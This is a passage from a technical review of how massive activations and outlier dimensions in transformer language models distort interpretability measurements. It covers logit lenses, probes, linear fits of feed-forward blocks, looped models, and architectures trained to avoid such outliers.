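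Puccetti and colleagues also found the opposite effect in BERT, which predicted common tokens more often without its outliers. Macocco and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of model and the way each study selected outliers. The edits also differed. Zeroing coordinates in every layer of BERT disrupts how it processes context, and a model that can't use context may fall back on common words. If the coordinates are zeroed only at the output, that processing stays intact and the edit directly removes the preference for common words.

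### A late change in a logit-lens reading

The effects on lens readings described here are inferred from the results of Macocco and colleagues, who did not use a lens. If a model adds its constant preference for common words in its last layer, lens readings from earlier layers will lack that preference. At the last layer, "the" and similar tokens will suddenly become more likely, the lens will predict fewer different tokens, and its accuracy will rise.

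The jump could be large. Adding 5 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 148 relative to a token whose logit is unchanged. In Llama-3-8B, the 12 outliers account for 7.4 points of accuracy. If the state one layer earlier lacked only their contribution, lens accuracy would rise by that amount at the last layer even though the model had computed nothing new about the context.

The size of the jump should differ between models. In Pythia-12B, the last feed-forward block and the weights and biases of the final normalisation all enlarge the outliers. The logit lens applies that normalisation at every depth, so earlier readings already include part of the preference. In Llama-3-8B, the enlargement seems to come only from the last feed-forward block, so the lens should miss more of it before then. OPT-13B and Gemma-9B should show little or no jump from this cause. A tuned lens can add its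 own constant at each layer, so it should reduce the jump in all models.

A measurement-only edit could test this. The experimenter would apply the final normalisation to each recorded state, replace the last-layer outlier coordinates with their last-layer averages, and then compute the lens predictions. If the late change disappeared, it came from the nearly constant outlier values and not from new processing of the text. It still wouldn't be purely a readout artifact, because the model's own accuracy falls when the outliers are set to zero. The lens would have detected a useful step that is nearly the same for every input.

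### Large dimensions that carry information about the input

Not every large coordinate is nearly constant. In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) looked for coordinates that matter for particular subjects among the 57 in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. They set one coordinate at a time to zero at all layers except the input embeddings.

For each subject, Roh and colleagues zeroed the coordinate whose removal lowered accuracy most. Average accuracy fell from 56.5% to 42.0% in Gemma-2-2B and from 73.3% to 22.0% in Qwen3-8B. These drops are somewhat inflated because they chose each coordinate from thousands using the same 50 questions on which they measured the drop, and each question changes a subject's accuracy by two percentage points.

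Ranking coordinates by their average size on 50 other questions from the same subject avoids this problem. Zeroing the top-ranked coordinate lowered accuracy by 11.4 points in Gemma and 37.6 in Qwen.

Several of these coordinates respond to meaning. In Gemma, coordinate 2106 reached values around 40 on "ATP" and "phosphorylation" in a biology question, while coordinate 1046 responded to numbers and mathematical symbols. Their variances also depended on the subject.

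| Coordinate | Variance in maths questions | Variance in biology questions | Variance in computer science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1046 | 92.0 | 59.7 | 73.5 |
| 2106 | 33.5 | 80.5 | 56.1 |
| 1807 | 56.7 | 57.1 | 105.1 |

As a control, Roh and colleagues zeroed a coordinate of the same rank from another subject, chosen at random. At rank 5, zeroing the subject's own coordinate lowered the score by 3.4 points, and zeroing the other subject's lowered it by 1.9. At rank 10, the drops were 3.4 and 1.8 points. Part of the effect is therefore specific to the subject, though these differences are small and zeroing coordinates from other subjects also lowers the score.

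Mean-ablation should harm a model that uses such coordinates, because replacing every value with the average would erase the difference between "ATP" and an ordinary word. This is again an inference, since Roh and colleagues only tested zeroing. A high variance shows that a coordinate carries information about the input, but the model might not use that information. The subject-specific damage from zeroing suggests that it does, but zeroing removes the coordinate's mean along with its variation, so the result doesn't show how much of the damage came from each.

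Coordinate 334 ranked first in both biology and maths. Its value averages about 2,044 across the layers at the BOS token but only about 120 to 150 at words such as "biology" and "mathematics". Zeroing it removes both a massive activation and a signal about the topic, so the two need separating. One way is to keep the coordinate's value at the BOS token and the first word, where it is also very large, and replace its value at every later token with an average. Any remaining damage would then point to the loss of the topic signal.

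The ranking averages each coordinate's size over all layers, so it doesn't show at which layer the subject signals arise. If a coordinate like 2106 grew suddenly at one layer, a similarity map might show a break there, and removing the coordinate from the recorded states would eliminate the break. But the break would still mark where information about the input became prominent, so its disappearance would not be enough to show that it was an artifact.

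## Probes and linear fits on badly scaled activations

Unlike cosine similarity and CKA, which are fixed formulas, a probe has weights that must be trained, and large activation values can interfere with the training. If a coordinate grows suddenly at some layer, probes may do worse from that layer onwards even though the hidden states still contain the information, so the fitting procedure can produce an apparent boundary. The same can happen when fitting a single linear map to approximate a layer.

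### How scale slows a probe down

Suppose a probe predicts a value $y$ from a hidden state $x$ as $w\cdot x$, and gradient descent adjusts $w$ to reduce half the mean squared error. Let $\lambda_1\ge\dots\ge\lambda_d$ be the variances of the centred inputs along their principal components, and $e_i$ the remaining error in the probe's weight along component $i$. After $t$ steps of size $\eta$,

$$e_i(t)=(1-\eta\lambda_i)^t\,e_i(0).$$

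The probe's weights diverge if the learning rate $\eta$ exceeds $2/\lambda_1$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of the activation covariance matrix, so the largest component limits the step size. Fitting the smallest component, with eigenvalue $\lambda_d$, then takes roughly $\kappa=\lambda_1/\lambda_d$ steps, where $\kappa$ is the matrix's condition number. The probe therefore learns small components last, even if they contain the information it needs to predict the label.

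Two coordinates are enough to show the effect. The first has a standard deviation of 100 and is independent of $y$. The second has a standard deviation of 1 and equals $y$ exactly. The condition number is 10,000. With weights that start at zero and a step size of $1/\lambda_1$, the probe explains the following share of the variance in $y$.

| Steps | Raw inputs | Standardised inputs |
|---|---|---|
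| 1 | 0.02% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 100% |
| 50,000 | over 99.99% | 100% |

If the first coordinate grew from 1 to 100 between two layers, the score of probes trained for 1,000 steps each would drop from 100% to 18%, even though the second coordinate hadn't changed.

Many probes also have a penalty on large weights, which treats coordinates unequally. If the penalty is $\alpha\|w\|^2$, added to the mean squared error, and the coordinates are uncorrelated, the best fit keeps only a fraction

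$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2+\alpha}$$

of the correct weight for a coordinate with standard deviation $\sigma_i$. For $\alpha=1$, this is 99.99% at a standard deviation of 100, 50% at 1 and 1% at 0.1. Longer training doesn't help, because the penalty changes the solution itself.

Standardising the inputs removes both problems in this example. It doesn't change the linear information, since every linear rule on the standardised coordinates has an equivalent on the raw ones. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, calls standardising essential for its probes because otherwise the size of the hidden states dominates the optimiser's steps. But standardising does not remove correlations between coordinates, so the condition number can stay high.

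The risk differs between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, in the final layers. Since Llama-3-8B has massive activations at the start token, these figures probably exclude that token. If so, a probe trained on ordinary words would have badly scaled inputs in Qwen but not in Llama.

Delisle and Tan measured how much a trained readout can gain from better scaling. When they removed the first principal component before training sparse autoencoders, the reconstruction error on the rest of the activation fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, where that component is most dominant, and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models they tested. Part of the gain may come from features that were no longer needed to reconstruct the large component.

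### How linear are feed-forward blocks?

Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, encountered the training problem in GPT-2, Pythia-160M and llama-160m. Each model has 12 blocks, numbered here from 0, whose inputs and outputs have 768 coordinates. Whipp recorded the inputs and outputs of every feed-forward block for about 15,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and fitted a linear map from inputs to outputs. The score, $R^2$, is the share of the output variance that the map predicts on held-out tokens.

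GPT-2's inputs have a condition number of about $3\times10^7$, and one output coordinate has about 100 times the median variance. At block 1, a linear layer trained for 3,000 steps reached an $R^2$ of 0.25, while solving the least-squares equations directly gave 0.95. The trained layer needed about 50,000 steps to match the direct solution. A layer with a few extra product terms needed only around a fifteenth as many steps, although those terms hardly improved the final fit. Most of the apparent nonlinearity therefore came from stopping the linear layer's training too early.

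The direct, or closed-form, solution is

$$W^*=\Sigma_{yx}\,\Sigma_{xx}^{-1},$$

where $\Sigma_{xx}$ is the covariance of the inputs and $\Sigma_{yx}$ the covariance between outputs and inputs. It has no step size, and rescaling an input coordinate only rescales its weight. (A condition number of this size can still cause rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic, so 64-bit is safer.)

The closed-form scores remain very uneven.

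| Block | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

GPT-2 and Pythia-160M have the same width, depth and activation function, so Whipp concludes that training determines which blocks are nearly linear. The profiles hardly changed on *Moby-Dick* or a book of mathematical puzzles, with correlations of at least 0.95 with the Wikipedia results. The jump between blocks 9 and 10 of GPT-2 is less certain. Block 10 scored 0.67 in the main survey and 0.74 with twice as many tokens, but averaged only 0.43 when Whipp rotated the held-out part of the text.

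### A good fit to one direction

The closed-form solution corrects the training but not the score, which still gives most weight to the coordinates that vary most. If output coordinate $j$ has variance $v_j$ and its own score $R_j^2$, the overall score is

$$R^2=\frac{\sum_j v_j R_j^2}{\sum_j v_j}.$$

Whipp therefore also reports the median of the $R_j^2$ and an effective rank, which is the smallest number of directions with which a linear map reaches 90% of the full score.

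| Block | $R^2$ | Median for single coordinates | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 202 |
| GPT-2, 1 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1 |
| GPT-2, 2 | 0.996 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Pythia-160M, 0 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 376 |
| Pythia-160M, 3 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 1 |
| llama-160m, 0 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 193 |

GPT-2 becomes more linear by the weighted score but less linear by the median over its first three blocks. At block 2, a single direction accounts for at least about 90% of the output variance, and the linear map predicts that direction almost perfectly but predicts a typical coordinate poorly.

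This direction may well be the one in which the block writes massive activations. In Pythia-160M, block 3 has a high score and an effective rank of 1, and Delisle and Tan measured a steep rise in the dominant component's share of the variance there. A linear map could score well on this block by distinguishing the few tokens that receive the large values. Whipp links the low-rank blocks to outlier features but doesn't trace them to particular tokens. Refitting the maps without tokens of unusual norm would test this explanation.

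### Replacing blocks with their linear fits

Whipp also put the linear maps into the running models, one block at a time, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text to test whether the models' predictions depend on what the maps fail to capture.

| Block replaced | $R^2$ of the map | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0 | 0.79 | +2.6 |
| GPT-2, 1 | 0.95 | +1.1 |
| GPT-2, 10 | 0.67 | +5.5 |
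| Pythia-160M, 0 | 0.92 | +52 |
| Pythia-160M, 1 | 0.45 | +63 |
| Pythia-160M, 10 | 0.86 | +12 |
| llama-160m, 0 | 0.96 | +76 |
| llama-160m, 1 | 0.47 | +19 |
| llama-160m, 3 | 0.98 | +40 |
| llama-160m, 10 | 0.56 | +8.8 |

A linear map's $R^2$ is a poor predictor of how much perplexity rises when the map replaces a block. Replacing block 0 of llama-160m with a linear map nearly tripled perplexity, raising it by 76 points from about 41, even though the map's $R^2$ was 0.96. Adding product terms to the map raised $R^2$ by only 0.002 but cut the increase in perplexity to 43 points. In two blocks of the larger TinyLlama-1.1B, linear maps explained just 4% to 7% of the variance, but replacing the blocks raised perplexity by only 2.9 to 5.1 points.

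Normalisation may explain part of the mismatch. $R^2$ adds up squared errors over all tokens, so tokens with enormous outputs affect it most. The next block rescales each token separately, and an error that is tiny next to a massive activation can be large for an ordinary token.

*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026), a study from the company fraQtl AI Research, found a similar mismatch by discarding directions from GPT-2's hidden states at blocks 3 to 8. Keeping only the 8 directions with the most variance, about 95% of the total, raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 directions, with about 99.9% of the variance, still raised it to 145. The model evidently depends on information in directions that barely affect a variance-weighted score.

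### Are transformers linear from layer to layer?

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, reported a linearity of 0.99 between neighbouring layers in GPT, LLaMA, OPT and other models. They centred the hidden states of two layers, scaled each table to a total size of 1 to get $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$, and computed

$$\text{linearity}=1-\min_A\|\tilde XA-\tilde Y\|_F^2 .$$

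The residual stream makes a high score almost inevitable, because a linear map can copy the earlier state exactly and has only the update left to predict. If the update is a tenth as large as the stream and no linear map can predict any of it, the score is still $1-0.01/1.01$, or 0.99. Subtracting the earlier state and predicting only the update gives a score of 0.

Massive activations can raise the score further. If the same direction holds 97% of the variance in both layers, a linear fit can score about 0.97 by copying that direction alone, however much the other directions change between the layers.

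When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted each layer's input from its output, leaving only the layer's update, the measured linearity fell. They plot the fall without giving a figure, but call it significant and attribute it to the small size of the updates. They also found that removing a few of the most linear layers, or replacing them with linear maps, did little harm. This shows that the model can do without some small updates, but not that its processing as a whole is linear.

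Salfati reports $R^2$ for whole-block updates with the earlier state subtracted. In Mistral 7B, it rises from 0.17 at block 0 to 0.45 at block 5, 0.58 at block 15, 0.64 at block 25 and 0.93 at block 31. In GPT-2, it is about 0.95 at every block, well above Whipp's scores of 0.2 to 0.4 for the middle feed-forward blocks.

The two measurements differ in that Salfati's updates include attention and the score doesn't subtract their mean. A constant part of the update therefore counts as variance for the map to explain. The maps also predict only the directions that hold 95% of the update's squared size, which makes 0.95 roughly the highest possible score. GPT-2's flat profile may therefore reflect the limit of the measure.

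Scale could also explain part of the rise in Mistral. Salfati's fits penalise large weights, and the hidden states are much smaller in early blocks than in late ones. If the penalty was the same at every depth, it would have restricted the early fits most. Repeating the fits on standardised inputs would show how much of the rise remains.

Replacing Mistral's last block with its linear map raised perplexity by 1.71 points, but replacing five blocks in sequence raised it by 151. Each replacement changes the inputs of the next block, so a map that fits the original inputs may fail on the new ones.

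### When one large dimension contains the answer

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, found models in which a single large dimension was nearly enough for a task, whereas the large dimensions discussed so far mostly interfered with the readout. They fine-tuned eight models on five yes-or-no language tasks, such as whether a film review is positive. In each fine-tuned model, they picked the coordinate of the final sentence vector with the highest variance and classified sentences by whether its value was above or below a threshold. They then repeated this for every other coordinate.

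| Model | Full model | Highest-variance coordinate | Best single coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% | 79.9% |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% | 83.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1% | 74.7% | 76.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7% | 75.0% | 81.9% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% | 82.2% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% | 87.7% |
| DistilBERT | 80.5% | 63.9% | 76.6% |
| Pythia-70M | 76.2% | 65.8% | 67.6% |

On film reviews, GPT-2 scored 91.8% with the full classifier and 91.7% with only one coordinate. A sharp rise in probe accuracy where such a coordinate appears would reflect real information about the task, even if deleting the coordinate removed the rise.

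BERT and RoBERTa also had single coordinates that worked almost as well as the full model, but these were usually not the coordinates with the highest variance. The figures for the best coordinate are probably a little too high, because they come from picking the top result among hundreds.

Rudman and colleagues also found that coordinates with more variance tended to classify better. Their search may have contributed to this, because it tried thresholds in steps of 0.5 for every coordinate. That step is small for GPT-2's largest coordinate, which has a standard deviation of about 59, but coarse for one that varies by only a few tenths.

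Rudman and colleagues' results apply to fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning raised the variance of GPT-2's largest outlier dimension from 619 to 3,512, so the dimension may contain much less about these tasks before fine-tuning. They also didn't test the model with the dimension deleted, and a probe can succeed on information that the model fails to use. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) found cases where models gave wrong answers about traffic scenes even though probes could read the relevant fact from their activations.

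### Four ways to repeat a probe

If probe accuracy changes sharply at the layer where a large dimension appears, the dimension may have disrupted the probe's training, it may encode the label the probe predicts, or the other dimensions may have changed at the same layer. Four repeat measurements can distinguish these explanations.

| Repeat measurement | Training disrupted | Large dimension contains the answer | Other dimensions changed |
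|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised inputs | change disappears | change remains | change remains |
| Closed-form fit, no penalty | change disappears | change remains | change remains |
| Large dimension removed | change disappears | change disappears, unless other dimensions contain the answer too | change remains |
| Large dimension alone | accuracy near chance | change remains | accuracy near chance |

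The first two remove the effect of scale on training, and the last two locate the information. Removing the dimension isn't enough to tell whether it disrupted training or contains the answer, because the change in accuracy may disappear in both cases. It can help to check whether accuracy originally rose or fell where the dimension appears, since disrupted training lowers it and new information raises it.

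A closed-form fit needs a numerical target, so the experimenter can code a yes-or-no label as 1 or −1. Without a penalty, the fit also needs many more examples than coordinates to avoid fitting noise. If several coordinates grow together, the experimenter should remove or isolate their shared direction instead of one coordinate.

Each removal requires training a new probe, because the old probe's weights may depend on the missing dimension. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes a related point about editing the model, which is that removing a single probe direction does not test whether the information is necessary. Repeating the removal and retraining would also strengthen broader claims about depth, such as Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' finding that probe accuracy peaks in the middle half of the network.

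## Models built or trained without massive activations

Editing the massive activations in a trained model can break the model. If an apparent layer boundary vanishes after the edit, it may be because the model no longer processes text normally at any depth. A model that never developed massive activations avoids this problem because it learned to work without them.

A model built or trained without massive activations is informative about a layer boundary only if the experimenter measures both whether the boundary is still there and how well the model performs. If the boundary is missing and the model performs poorly, poor processing could explain the missing boundary. Most of the studies described here measured only one of the two. Separately trained models also tend to differ in several ways at once, which makes it harder to attribute a difference between them to massive activations.

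### The mixing score in looped models

A looped model sends its hidden states through the same block of layers repeatedly, which adds computation without adding weights. Some looped models also have ordinary layers before and after the loop. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues tested whether each pass through the loop repeats the stages found in an ordinary model.

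Their main readout is a mixing score, which measures how widely tokens spread their attention. If $a_{ij}$ is the share of attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$ in a text of $T$ tokens, the score for one attention head is

$$\text{mixing score}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{i}a_{ij}\log a_{ij}}{\log i}.$$

The score is 0 if every token attends to just one token, and 1 if every token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. Blayney and colleagues averaged the score over the heads in a layer and over texts.

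They adapted it from the score of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, which could not reach 1 even when attention was perfectly uniform. The first token can attend only to itself, so its entropy is always 0, and other early tokens can attend to only a few tokens, which limits their entropy. In a text of 100 tokens, dividing every token's entropy by $\log T$ gives perfectly uniform attention a score of 0.79, while the new formula gives it 1.

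An attention sink lowers the score. If the hundredth token gives 80% of its attention to the start token and divides the rest equally among the other 99 tokens, it contributes a value of 0.31. A head that attends only to the previous token scores 0, the same as a head that attends only to the start token, so a low score is not enough to identify a sink. Blayney and colleagues therefore also recorded the sink rate and a measure of how much attention falls on a few tokens, whichever tokens those are.

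As with the original score, large values in the hidden state can't distort this score directly. They can still lower it by attracting attention, but that drop would reflect a real change in how the model moves information.

Blayney and colleagues measured four looped models on 256 maths problems. For each model, they combined the scores of the layers before the loop, in one pass through it and after it into a single profile, then correlated that profile with an ordinary model's. The ordinary model was Llama 3.2 1B for all but Parcae, which they compared with a model of the same design and size trained with a single loop.

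| Model | Layers before, in and after the loop | Where it normalises the residual stream | Correlation with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | nowhere | 0.89 |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | nowhere | 0.81 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | after each loop | 0.47 |
| Huginn-0125 | 2, 4, 2 | after every block | −0.24 |

The high correlation for Retrofitted Llama is unsurprising, because its developers built it from Llama 3.2 1B. Parcae learned its stages from scratch.

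### Huginn-0125

Huginn-0125 normalises the residual stream itself after each attention and feed-forward block, and not only the copies that the blocks receive:

$$\hat x=n\big(x+\mathrm{Attn}(n(x))\big),\qquad x'=n\big(\hat x+\mathrm{FFN}(n(\hat x))\big).$$

RMSNorm gives a state with 4,096 coordinates a length of 64 (before the learned gains), so no single coordinate could reach the threshold of 100 for a massive activation. The states of all tokens also have about the same length, which rules out the usual cause of the compression valley.

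Blayney and colleagues found that Huginn's mixing profile was unlike that of any ordinary model they knew of, and that its matrix entropy showed no recognisable stages. They attribute this to the model's repeated normalisation, which prevents massive activations from forming.

The explanation is plausible, but Huginn differs from Llama 3.2 1B in many other ways. It has 3.5 billion parameters but only eight distinct layers, so its correlation of −0.24 is based on eight points and is hard to distinguish from zero. It also starts from a random state and feeds the text back in at every loop, a design called input injection. In small models that Blayney and colleagues trained, adding input injection without changing normalisation made the early loops less like an ordinary model and the last loop more like one. Parcae's stages also differ from those of older language models, and Blayney and colleagues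 attribute this to other details of its design.

A fairer test would train Huginn twice, with and without the normalised stream. This may work only at a small scale, since developers of large looped models have reported unstable training with the usual placement of normalisation. Blayney and colleagues ran a similar test for a different property. In a 140-million-parameter Parcae model, they replaced the part that carries the state from one loop to the next with multiplication by a single number $\rho$, then trained copies with different values of $\rho$ for at most 16 loops. With $\rho=0.25$, the mixing profile and perplexity stayed steady over up to 128 loops, but with $\rho=1$, the profile drifted and perplexity rose. The experiment is a good template for testing normalisation because it changed one setting and measured both stages and performance.

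Huginn does change with depth by other measures. Blayney and colleagues trained linear probes to choose the correct answer to school science questions from the average hidden state after each layer. The probes' accuracy on Huginn rose steeply over roughly the first ten loops and then levelled off. A start token can't have dominated these averages, because the hidden states of all tokens in Huginn have similar norms.

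Across the looped models, probe accuracy broadly peaked in the middle layers, even though Huginn and Ouro lacked the usual entropy profile. This is some evidence against the idea that low entropy is what makes middle layers useful to probes. Ouro's mixing profile also moderately resembled Llama's, with a correlation of 0.64 in the first loop, but its entropy followed a different course. Mixing and entropy can therefore vary separately, as sinks and entropy did in the edited Pythia 410M.

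### Removing the large values from Retrofitted Llama

To support their explanation for Huginn, Blayney and colleagues also edited Retrofitted Llama as it ran. They zeroed the output of the second layer's feed-forward block, which writes the massive activations. This layer runs only once, before the loop, but the altered states enter every loop. The edited model's stages no longer resembled those of ordinary Llama, and Blayney and colleagues suggest that looped models need massive activations for the stages to emerge.

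One objection to this experiment is that the edit may have damaged the model, a problem that models trained without large values would avoid. Blayney and colleagues plot the edited model's stages but do not report its task accuracy or perplexity. The damage could be severe, since zeroing massive activations multiplied the perplexity of Llama 3.2 1B by about 690 in tests by Owen and colleagues.

The edit was also broad because it zeroed the block's output at every token, whereas Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed it only at the start token of LLaMA3 8B. The stages might have changed because ordinary tokens lost information. Zeroing the feed-forward output of another early layer would provide a control, because it would cause similar disruption but leave the massive activations in place.

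Even if editing a trained model's massive activations did no general damage, it could show only that this model needs them to display its stages. A model trained without them might develop the same stages in another way.

### Explicit attention biases in GPT-2

Sun and colleagues changed the attention block so that a model would have less reason to develop massive activations. They gave each head two extra learned vectors, a key $k'$ and a value vector $v'$:

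$$\mathrm{Attention}=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top\;\;k']}{\sqrt d}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^\top\end{bmatrix}.$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the tokens' query, key and value vectors, and $d$ is the width of each vector. The added $k'$ and $v'$ act as the key and value of an extra token that exists only inside the attention block. If a token gives 80% of its attention to $k'$, the head outputs $0.8\,v'$ plus a smaller contribution from the real tokens. The head can therefore add a constant vector without any token needing enormous values in the residual stream.

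Sun and colleagues trained three small GPT-2 models: a standard one, one with a sink token before the text, and one with the explicit biases. They report that all three performed the same at convergence. Massive activations disappeared only in the model with biases, where the largest values instead grew gradually from layer to layer.

The standard and biased versions of GPT-2 would be well suited to testing an apparent boundary, because they share most of their design and perform equally well. But Sun and colleagues did not compare their entropy, lens readings, probe results or layer similarities. We therefore know that GPT-2 can work without massive activations, but not whether its apparent boundaries disappear when massive activations are absent.

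Owen and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on 50 billion tokens and confirmed that the biases reduce massive activations. The model with the biases scored consistently lower on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. They take this as a reason not to judge such models by loss alone.

### Six versions of a 1B LLaMA-type model

Owen and colleagues then trained a LLaMA-type model on 100 billion tokens. The model had about one billion parameters, 16 layers and 2,048 coordinates. They tried the attention biases and two other changes, separately and in combination.

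Dynamic Tanh replaces every normalisation layer with a function that squashes each coordinate separately. The function levels off for large inputs, so increasing a coordinate from 50 to 1,000 barely changes its output. A large coordinate also no longer shrinks the others, because they don't share a divisor. Target Variance Rescaling keeps the spread of the weights near a chosen value during training.

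The table gives the largest and median activation magnitudes and the average accuracy on seven tasks. The last column uses these magnitudes to give a rough estimate of one token's share of the sum of squared activations over a 100-token text. The estimate assumes that this token has one large coordinate and that every other value in the text has the median magnitude.

| Version | Largest | Median | Task accuracy | Large token's estimated share |
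|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,416 | 0.8 | 50.3% | 94% |
| Attention biases | 1,512 | 3.1 | 49.6% | 54% |
| Dynamic Tanh | 47 | 1.8 | 49.9% | 1% |
| Variance rescaling | 235 | 0.2 | 52.5% | 87% |
| Biases and rescaling | 158 | 0.7 | 52.0% | 21% |
| Dynamic Tanh and rescaling | 45 | 1.3 | 50.3% | 2% |

The attention biases did not lower the largest value, so the result from GPT-2 does not hold for every architecture. Owen and colleagues count this version as still having massive activations, although its largest value is only about 490 times the median. The typical activation grew while the absolute size of the largest value barely changed, so the largest value should distort a readout less than before.

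Variance rescaling reduces the largest value from 1,416 to 235, but it also shrinks the median, so one token could still dominate the entropy. An experimenter who looked only at the largest value could wrongly assume that the source of an artifact was gone.

The versions with Dynamic Tanh should have no entropy valley caused by a single large token, but this is untested because Owen and colleagues didn't measure entropy or layer similarity, or use lenses or probes. They compared task scores, not loss, and with rescaling added, average accuracy equaled that of the standard model. The initial weights in these versions had a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.006 in the standard model, because other settings gave much worse task scores.

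They compared attention maps and found that attention stayed concentrated on a few tokens in every version, though less strongly with Dynamic Tanh. Attention sinks therefore do not require large values, which agrees with the normalisation experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues.

In the version with attention biases, attention concentrated on the extra key from layer 3 to layer 6 and then returned to the BOS token. A plot of attention to the BOS token could therefore show a boundary near layer 6, several layers after the massive activations appeared. The heads' attention would really shift at this boundary, but the constant they receive might serve the same purpose on both sides.

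### A protected channel for the answer

Changing a model's design may not remove its outliers. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Maruthi Vemula tested whether massive activations arise because the model uses the residual stream both as a workspace and to store its answer. If so, storing the answer in a separate channel should make them unnecessary in the residual stream.

Vemula's model has a scratch stream $D$, which layers can write to and erase from, and a protected stream $C$, which layers can only add to:

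$$C_\ell=C_{\ell-1}+c_\ell\,P(D_\ell).$$

The gate $c_\ell$ controls how much the model adds, and $P$ is a learned map. By the end of training, the output matrix reads only $C$. The design reduces to a standard transformer if the gates are set suitably and the output is read from $D$, which makes the comparison fairer.

Vemula trained models with 160 and 290 million parameters on educational web text. Perplexity was about 41 for all the smaller models and between 55.4 and 57.7 for the larger ones, so the new design did not noticeably change performance at either size. The larger models did worse than the smaller ones, which is unusual, and they may have needed more training.

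The table describes the most prominent coordinate in each 290-million-parameter model. Persistence is the share of layers in which that coordinate stands out most. The size ratio is the largest coordinate's average magnitude divided by the median coordinate's. Start-token concentration is the coordinate's magnitude at the first token divided by its average magnitude over all tokens.

| Stream | Persistence | Size ratio | Start-token concentration |
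|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 92% | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard model with normalised queries and keys | 50% | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Protected stream | 58% | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Protected stream, stronger penalty on additions | 96% | 6.3 | 4.69 |
| Scratch stream | 50% | 17.8 | 2.63 |

The protected stream still had an outlier, which was more concentrated on the start token than the standard model's. A penalty that made the model add to the stream more sparingly made the outlier more concentrated and more persistent. Vemula concludes that the model rebuilds the outlier wherever it reads its answer from, because the outlier has a function.

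A simpler explanation is that the map $P$ copied the outlier from the scratch stream into the protected one. $P$ starts training as the identity, so at first it passes every coordinate across unchanged. The most prominent coordinate was number 22 in both streams, as expected if the outlier was copied. The penalty could also raise persistence simply because a stream that receives few additions hardly changes, so its largest coordinate stays the same from layer to layer.

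The outliers are also much milder than massive activations in larger models. A coordinate that is 1,000 at the first token of a 1,000-token text and 1 at every other token would have a start-token concentration of about 500, while the values here are below 5. The standard model's concentration of 1.01 means that its outlier was about as large at the start token as elsewhere, so that model did not have the usual pattern. Vemula acknowledges that the magnitudes are modest and that each configuration had only one training run.

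The experiment measured performance but not stages of processing, so it can't show whether a boundary depends on the outliers. The outliers also did not fully disappear. Normalising the queries and keys is a much simpler change and reduced the size ratio just as much, so the model with that change would be a better candidate for repeating the readouts.

### Variable-width models

Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026), in *Variable-Width Transformers*, measured both performance and changes with depth. They trained models whose layers narrow until 75% of the way through the network, where a layer uses 30% of the usual number of coordinates, and then widen again. Coordinates that a layer doesn't use bypass it unchanged and are used again once a later layer is wide enough to include them.

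When both had two billion parameters, the variable-width model had a loss of 2.726 and the standard model had a loss of 2.751. The variable-width model's perplexity was therefore about 2.5% lower. Its average accuracy on 11 tasks was 57.2%, compared with 56.1% for the standard model. The variable-width models also had lower loss at the three smaller sizes tested.

The standard model's entropy dropped to almost zero in the middle layers. The variable-width model's entropy fell in the early layers but stayed higher from the middle to the end. Wu and colleagues suggest the narrow layers lead the model to use its available directions more evenly.

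Part of this result may come from how the hidden state was defined. The blocks use 480 coordinates at the narrowest layer and roughly 3,100 at the widest (inferred from the width schedule and the matched parameter count). Wu and colleagues calculated entropy from the whole stream, including the coordinates that bypass a layer. About 85% of the coordinates at the narrowest layer were therefore copies from earlier layers, which could keep the entropy high even if the active coordinates had collapsed onto a few directions.

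However, the copies could not mask a start token with enormous coordinates, because such a token would lower the entropy whether those coordinates were active or copied. The higher entropy is so far only indirect evidence that no single token dominates as strongly as in the standard model, since the main analysis does not include the sizes of individual activations.

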